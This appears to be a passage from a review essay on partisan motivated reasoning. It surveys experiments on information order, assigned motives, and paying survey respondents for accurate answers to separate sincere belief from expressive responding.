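Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this property to look for motives in realistic political material. They relied on Little's (2025) idea that people more readily take in information when they know it favours their side. A Democrat who already knows that Democrats support a measure may skim the reasons against it. If she learns her party's position only after reading the reasons, she can't filter them because they are already in her memory.

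For the first study, the researchers recruited 1,500 Americans who identified with one of the two main parties and showed them six real state ballot propositions. One was Colorado's 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each proposition, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the opposite. Participants also read a short reason for or against each proposition, either before or after the politicians' names, and said how likely they were to vote for it.

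The results showed much of what psychologists usually interpret as bias. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 points compared with one from the other party, more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favour instead of one against. People rated reasons that fitted their initial view about 10 points better on a 100-point scale. But the endorsement had no more effect when it came first. The estimated difference was −0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so the predicted increase is unlikely to exceed about 1 point. People also weren't clearly better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

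The result casts doubt on inferring a motive from ratings of persuasiveness alone. But most people had no strong feelings about these propositions, and two politicians' names may not have been enough to create any. Little and Nunnari needed neutral topics because people already know their party's side on issues like abortion or tax cuts. The order test therefore doesn't work for the issues where one would most expect a motive.

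In a second study, with another 1,500 participants, the researchers left out the parties and asked people to write an argument. They randomly assigned each person to argue for or against a proposition, and to learn their side either before or after reading four short pieces of information about it. Participants could win a bonus if the researchers found their argument more persuasive than someone else's.

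People who learned which side they would argue only after reading the information were 7 points more likely to vote for the proposition if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. The difference was nearly 12 points among those who knew their side from the start. About half of this extra effect appeared while they were reading, before they started writing. People who knew their side in advance also made more use of the information that supported it, although they did not remember it significantly better.

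Participants might report agreeing with their own essays only because they think the researchers expect it, but that pressure should have been similar in both groups, and the order still mattered. It is less clear that participants wanted their side to be right. Someone preparing to argue a case for money has a practical reason to notice whatever helps it, and that selective attention may have shaped their beliefs. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists, who argue for a living, may be more prone to this than ordinary voters. That would fit the behaviour of the Danish councillors who became more partisan when they had to justify themselves.

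Little and Nunnari concede that no order effect would appear if a motive altered only people's prior beliefs, as Nora's does. They think such a motive is nearly impossible to detect with any study design, but less harmful in the long run, because people who process new evidence fairly will eventually converge.

In a related design, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compared how far people changed their beliefs when they learned a fact and when they considered the same fact as a hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less when the information was real, particularly if it was unfavourable. One explanation is that they have less reason to protect themselves from a fact that may not be true. Another is that people asked to suppose a fact is true have to set aside their doubts about its source, while people who are simply told it don't.

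### Creating the motive

The most reliable way around Little's proof is to assign the motive at random. Two large groups formed at random start with the same beliefs on average. If researchers then give one group a reason to want some conclusion and its beliefs shift, the assignment caused the shift, even if the motive works exactly as Nora's does.

The experiment that put people on arbitrary teams, and found that they favoured their own side, comes closest to separating motive from prior belief. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny, one of the researchers, concluded that correcting misinformation isn't just about "having the facts", and noted that there are few effective ways to address the motivated part. A sceptic could still say that people infer what their team is like from what they are like themselves,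 as in "I'm honest, so my team probably is too", which needn't involve motive. Loyalty to a newly assigned team may also be a poor guide to loyalty to the party someone's parents voted for.

Researchers can't assign people to real parties, but they can try to strengthen or weaken the motives that come with party loyalty. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) reports an experiment in which partisans put in an adversarial frame of mind dismissed unwelcome information more. Hostility may have made them want to win, but it may equally have made them think the other side less honest, in which case Druckman and McGrath's objection applies again.

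Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that earlier attempts to manipulate motives all included some political information, which could change people's expectations as well as their wishes. Merola's experiment used two motives that are not political in themselves, the need to feel good about oneself and the need to belong. More than 2,000 Americans answered a first survey. About a week later, the researchers told some that they had done well or badly, and others that their answers had been similar to or different from everyone else's. Most of this feedback was invented, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

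Participants then played ten rounds of a game based on Hill's and were paid for accuracy. Five rounds concerned unemployment under Biden and Trump, which was meant to be unwelcome to Democrats, and five concerned the deficit under Trump and Obama, which was meant to be unwelcome to Republicans. If people distort facts to protect their self-esteem or their place in a group, participants whose self-esteem or sense of belonging had been lowered should have learned differently from the others. The conference abstract describes this comparison but doesn't report results.

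Even this manipulation may not isolate motive. A participant who hears that she did badly on a set of questions, or that most people answered differently, has learned something about her own judgment and should probably trust her first guess less and the game's signals more. An unbiased participant might therefore change how she learns, so a difference between the groups wouldn't by itself prove a motive.

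### Which of these tests concern the effects of policy

Most of these experiments concerned what happened rather than what caused it. Tappin and colleagues asked whether statements about wages and unemployment were true, and Merola's game dealt with unemployment and deficits under different presidents. Little and Nunnari asked people how they would vote on a proposition, a choice that depends on their values as well as the proposition's likely effects.

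Thaler's topics are closer to policy attribution, and included homicides and gun reform, violent crime and refugees, and upward mobility after tax cuts. But participants judged whether a source was honest about a number. Someone could accept that homicides fell after a gun law and still attribute the fall to something else. The experiment would not detect that disagreement about cause, which is what much of the political argument is about.

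Merola, Lyons and Reifler, in *Biased Partisan Processing of Factual Information*, asked people to judge whether a hypothetical ban on concealed handguns had worked. They varied the incentives for answering correctly, which tests how people respond to a stronger wish to be accurate but does not create a partisan motive. The imaginary tax used by Gelpí and colleagues is a better example of manipulating a motive in a causal judgment, though the motive was not partisan and the tax made no detectable difference. Caddick and Rottman's graphs were about real presidents, but the disguise removed the influence of people's knowledge as well as their loyalty.

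Little and Nunnari's design would work for studying credit and blame with little change. All participants could see the same economic record and the same facts about oil prices and interest rates, but half would learn the president's party before the other facts and half afterwards. An unbiased Republican might well judge a Republican president more kindly than a Democratic one because of his prior beliefs about the parties, but learning the party first would give him no reason to be kinder still.

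## Paying people to answer accurately

Tests that separate a motive from a prior belief still depend on people reporting what they believe. If much of the gap between partisans comes from expressive responding, meaning answers given to show support for a side rather than to report a belief, the gap is a poor guide to how partisans judge evidence.

The usual way to find out is to offer some respondents, chosen at random, a small payment for each correct answer. A loyal answer then costs money if the respondent knows it is wrong. Let m be the payment, h the probability she gives to the answer she thinks likeliest, and l the probability she gives to the answer that would suit her party. If supporting her party is worth e to her, she will give the loyal answer when

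e > m × (h − l)

Suppose a Democrat surveyed under George W. Bush thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that unemployment is about 5 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is about 8 per cent, which would reflect worse on Bush. If a correct answer earns $2, answering 8 instead of 5 costs her $1.20 on average. If she is much less sure, and puts the chances at 25 and 20 per cent, it costs her 10 cents. Payment should therefore change the answers of people who know the facts much more than those of people who are guessing.

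### Questions about the economy

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) offered money for correct answers in two national surveys of Americans, one of 618 people in 2004 and one of 1,511 in 2008. They paid $1 per correct answer in the first and $2 in the second. Each survey asked five questions on subjects such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Respondents had 60 to 90 seconds per question, which left little time to look up the answers.

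Without payment, 39.6 per cent of partisans' answers were mistakes that favoured their own party and 28.1 per cent were mistakes that favoured the other party, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias by nearly half, to 6.1 points, mainly because people got more answers right. This estimate is rough because the reduction had a standard error of 2.6 points, so payment could plausibly have removed anything from almost none of the bias to almost all of it.

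In 2008, Prior and colleagues also told one unpaid group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to be accurate. The bias was 3.4 points in this group, 3.8 points in the paid group, and 9.9 points among people who got neither money nor the appeal. They conclude that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as opinion questions unless something prompts them not to. When the questions mentioned Bush, money and appeals had about half as much effect, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

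Incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics, as the formula predicts. Among people who got no incentive, the more knowledgeable were more biased, much as the motivated numeracy hypothesis predicts for numerate people. Incentives removed that pattern. At least some knowledgeable partisans could therefore have given better answers than they normally did.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments in a 2008 election survey and with online workers in 2012, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. According to Prior and colleagues, small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. Bullock and colleagues left out questions on which the parties didn't differ without payment, which would slightly exaggerate the reduction if some of the gaps on the questions they kept were partly due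 to chance.

In the second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap shrank further. Suppose the Democrat who is only guessing can earn 60 cents by answering "don't know". Her best guess earns 50 cents on average and her loyal guess 40, so the loyal answer now costs her 20 cents instead of 10. The researchers found that people often recognise when they don't know the answer. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from people who have no firm belief and give their party's answer.

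Other studies have found smaller effects on average. Matthew Graham, who ran the pandemic experiments with Singh, reanalysed 44 American studies covering 242 questions. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports that payments, appeals and similar methods shrank the partisan gap by about 25 per cent on average, and payments alone by about a third. The effect was no larger among people with stronger party loyalties or more education. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 result for political knowledge, although education is only a rough measure of what people know about politics.

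### Paying for a correct reading of new data

These questions mostly tested what people already knew. Khanna and Sood (2018) instead paid people to report new information accurately, using a version of the table task. They told participants about the money only after showing them the data, so the payment could not have made people read the table more carefully unless they went back to it. Any improvement should therefore have come mostly from people who had understood the table but would otherwise have given their party's answer.

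Payment made some participants more accurate, so part of what researchers had taken for misreading was a reluctance to report an unwelcome result. Participants also showed little bias in recalling the data. But the people whom Khanna and Sood paid to report unwelcome facts became more biased when they judged how credible those facts were. Similarly, British voters in Bisgaard's study accepted that there was a recession but disagreed about who was responsible.

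Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2023) tested whether payment would reduce motivated reasoning among partisans of high and low numeracy. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, they announced the payment before showing people data about mask mandates, so the money could affect how hard people worked on the figures as well as how honestly they reported them. Their experiment is among the failed replications of motivated numeracy.

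Using both timings in one experiment would help separate effort from honesty. However, the late announcement works only for the first question, because after that people expect payment and may read more carefully from the start.

### What the money changes

When payment narrows a gap, one explanation is that people had been hiding what they believed, as some certainly do. Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15 per cent of Republicans chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats. Republicans and Democrats are unlikely to have differed this much in what they saw.

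Money can also change the belief itself. Few people remember the unemployment rate, so most work out an answer when asked. A Republican who gives it little thought may start from the idea that a Democratic president is doing a bad job and sincerely conclude that unemployment must be high. Political scientists, including Bullock and Lenz in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019), call this congenial inference. If a correct answer earns him a dollar, he may think for longer, remember that his sister found work easily after losing her job, and lower his estimate.

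Why paid and unpaid answers differ matters outside surveys, because nobody pays voters to be accurate. If unpaid respondents rely on a quick inference that they also use to judge a government, their unpaid answers may better predict how they will vote. If they were lying to the pollster, the paid answers are a better guide to what they believe.

Extra effort doesn't always correct mistakes, though. Marginal Revolution's *Do better incentives limit cognitive biases?* (2020) describes experiments by Benjamin Enke and colleagues with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The students worked on problems that people often get wrong, for no payment, a standard payment or one a hundred times larger. Even the largest payments, worth more than a month's income, did not come close to eliminating the errors.

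Payment may also lead people to guess what the researcher will count as correct. Someone who thinks the government hides the true unemployment rate might give the official figure to collect the money, without believing it. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the official rate, but that doesn't work for a rumour whose believers distrust the official sources. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, tried several ways of reducing expressive responding, in which people endorse claims they don't believe, about political rumours, including that Obama is a Muslim. He found little evidence of it.

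### The 2024 election

Partisans' views of the economy swung so sharply after the 2024 election that many of their answers looked insincere. Graham tested whether they were in April and May 2025. He asked more than 2,800 American adults to predict figures for GDP growth, unemployment and inflation that had not yet come out, so nobody could look up the answers. He offered a randomly chosen group $2 for a correct prediction.

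PsyPost reports that Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the offer of payment and 0.38 with it, a drop small enough to be chance. The gap did not change when the answers were scored a second way. People in the paid group spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look up information, so the money made them try harder. But their written reasoning was much the same as the unpaid group's. Graham concludes that the partisan gap was mostly genuine.

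The $2 may have been a weaker incentive than it seems, because forecasts are uncertain. If someone gives her honest prediction a 15 per cent chance of being right and a loyal one 5 per cent, answering honestly raises her expected payment by only 20 cents. The study also can't rule out a modest effect. A reduction of a quarter in the gap, the average in Graham's reanalysis, would have been 0.11 standard deviations. In a survey of this size, that is hard to distinguish from the observed 0.06.

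A sincere forecast can still be wishful. In April 2025, for example, a prediction of growth depended partly on what the forecaster expected Trump's policies to do. Paying people for accuracy can help show whether they believe their answers, but not whether they believe them because of hope or a prior belief.

People's spending suggests that many of these expectations are sincere. Prior and colleagues cite research by Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, who found that supporters of the winning party became more optimistic about the economy after an election and planned to spend more. Spending then rose in areas where many of them lived.

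Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports that Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar also concluded that partisan gaps on factual questions are mostly genuine. They let people choose which information to consult before answering, and paying them for accurate answers didn't change those choices. According to a Polarization Research Lab summary, it remains unclear how respondents reconciled their wrong answers with ample evidence against them.

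### Is insincerity overstated?

Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that researchers have often overstated the evidence for insincere answers. When paying people for accuracy narrows the gap between the two sides' answers, the size of the change doesn't measure how many people were lying, because some may have relied on a quick inference and others may have been unsure.

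Malka and Adelman also question Prior and colleagues' conclusion that insincerity is "good news for democracy". The hopeful argument is that partisans who privately know the facts can use them when they vote. Malka and Adelman reply that the urge to support one's side in a survey also strongly influences political behaviour. For example, a Trump supporter who says the 2020 election was stolen without really believing it may still act out of the same loyalty. Graham objects that someone who doesn't believe a claim should not count as a believer just because he behaves like one. Which point matters more depends on whether a researcher wants to know what people think or predict what they will do.

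The amount of expressive responding also varies by subject. Graham and Yair (2023) found that belief in fraud at the 2020 election was unusually sincere, unlike belief in Trump's earlier claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. In Graham's reanalysis, the evidence for expressive responding was especially strong on the economy, guns and immigration, which are common topics in experiments on causal judgment. It was among the weakest on Covid-19, so expressive responding may be less of a problem for the pandemic experiments on credit and blame. However, studies of different subjects also used different methods, which may explain some of the variation.

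### Credit and blame have no answer key

All of these payments were for facts, forecasts or readings of data. A researcher can't pay people for correctly saying how much of a recovery was due to the president, because nobody knows the answer. Paying people to match the average opinion of economists would mainly test whether they knew what economists think. Someone who distrusted economists could give the economists' answer for the money without agreeing with it.

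Researchers could pay people for correct answers to factual questions, such as whether employment grew faster after a tax cut. But Khanna and Sood's results suggest that the bias may then shift to the question of who deserves credit, which has no answer to check. Partisans who are paid to admit that employment grew may be more determined to credit someone else. A survey could test this by paying a random half of its respondents for correct factual answers, then asking everyone about credit without payment.

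Researchers can ask people to be accurate even when a question has no correct answer, and in 2008 such an appeal worked as well as money on factual questions. But Graham and Singh's request for even-handed answers didn't detectably reduce selective attribution, perhaps because respondents meant what they said about the president's responsibility.

Researchers can also use invented data, as Blanco and colleagues did, and decide what causes what. They could then pay participants for recognising that a government's actions had no effect. If left-wing and right-wing participants still favoured their own parties, they would probably be reporting what they believed. But people may care less about misjudging an imaginary government than about giving credit to a real president they dislike.

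Another method is to let people give their opinion of the president before they answer the factual question. A Republican may think the economy is doing well under a Democrat but that the president had nothing to do with it. If the survey asks only about the economy, he may call it bad to avoid seeming to praise the president. If he can first say that the president deserves no credit, he has less reason to misreport the economy. This approach has had mixed results on other subjects. In Graham's reanalysis, only one of the five articles that used it provided consistent evidence of expressive responding.
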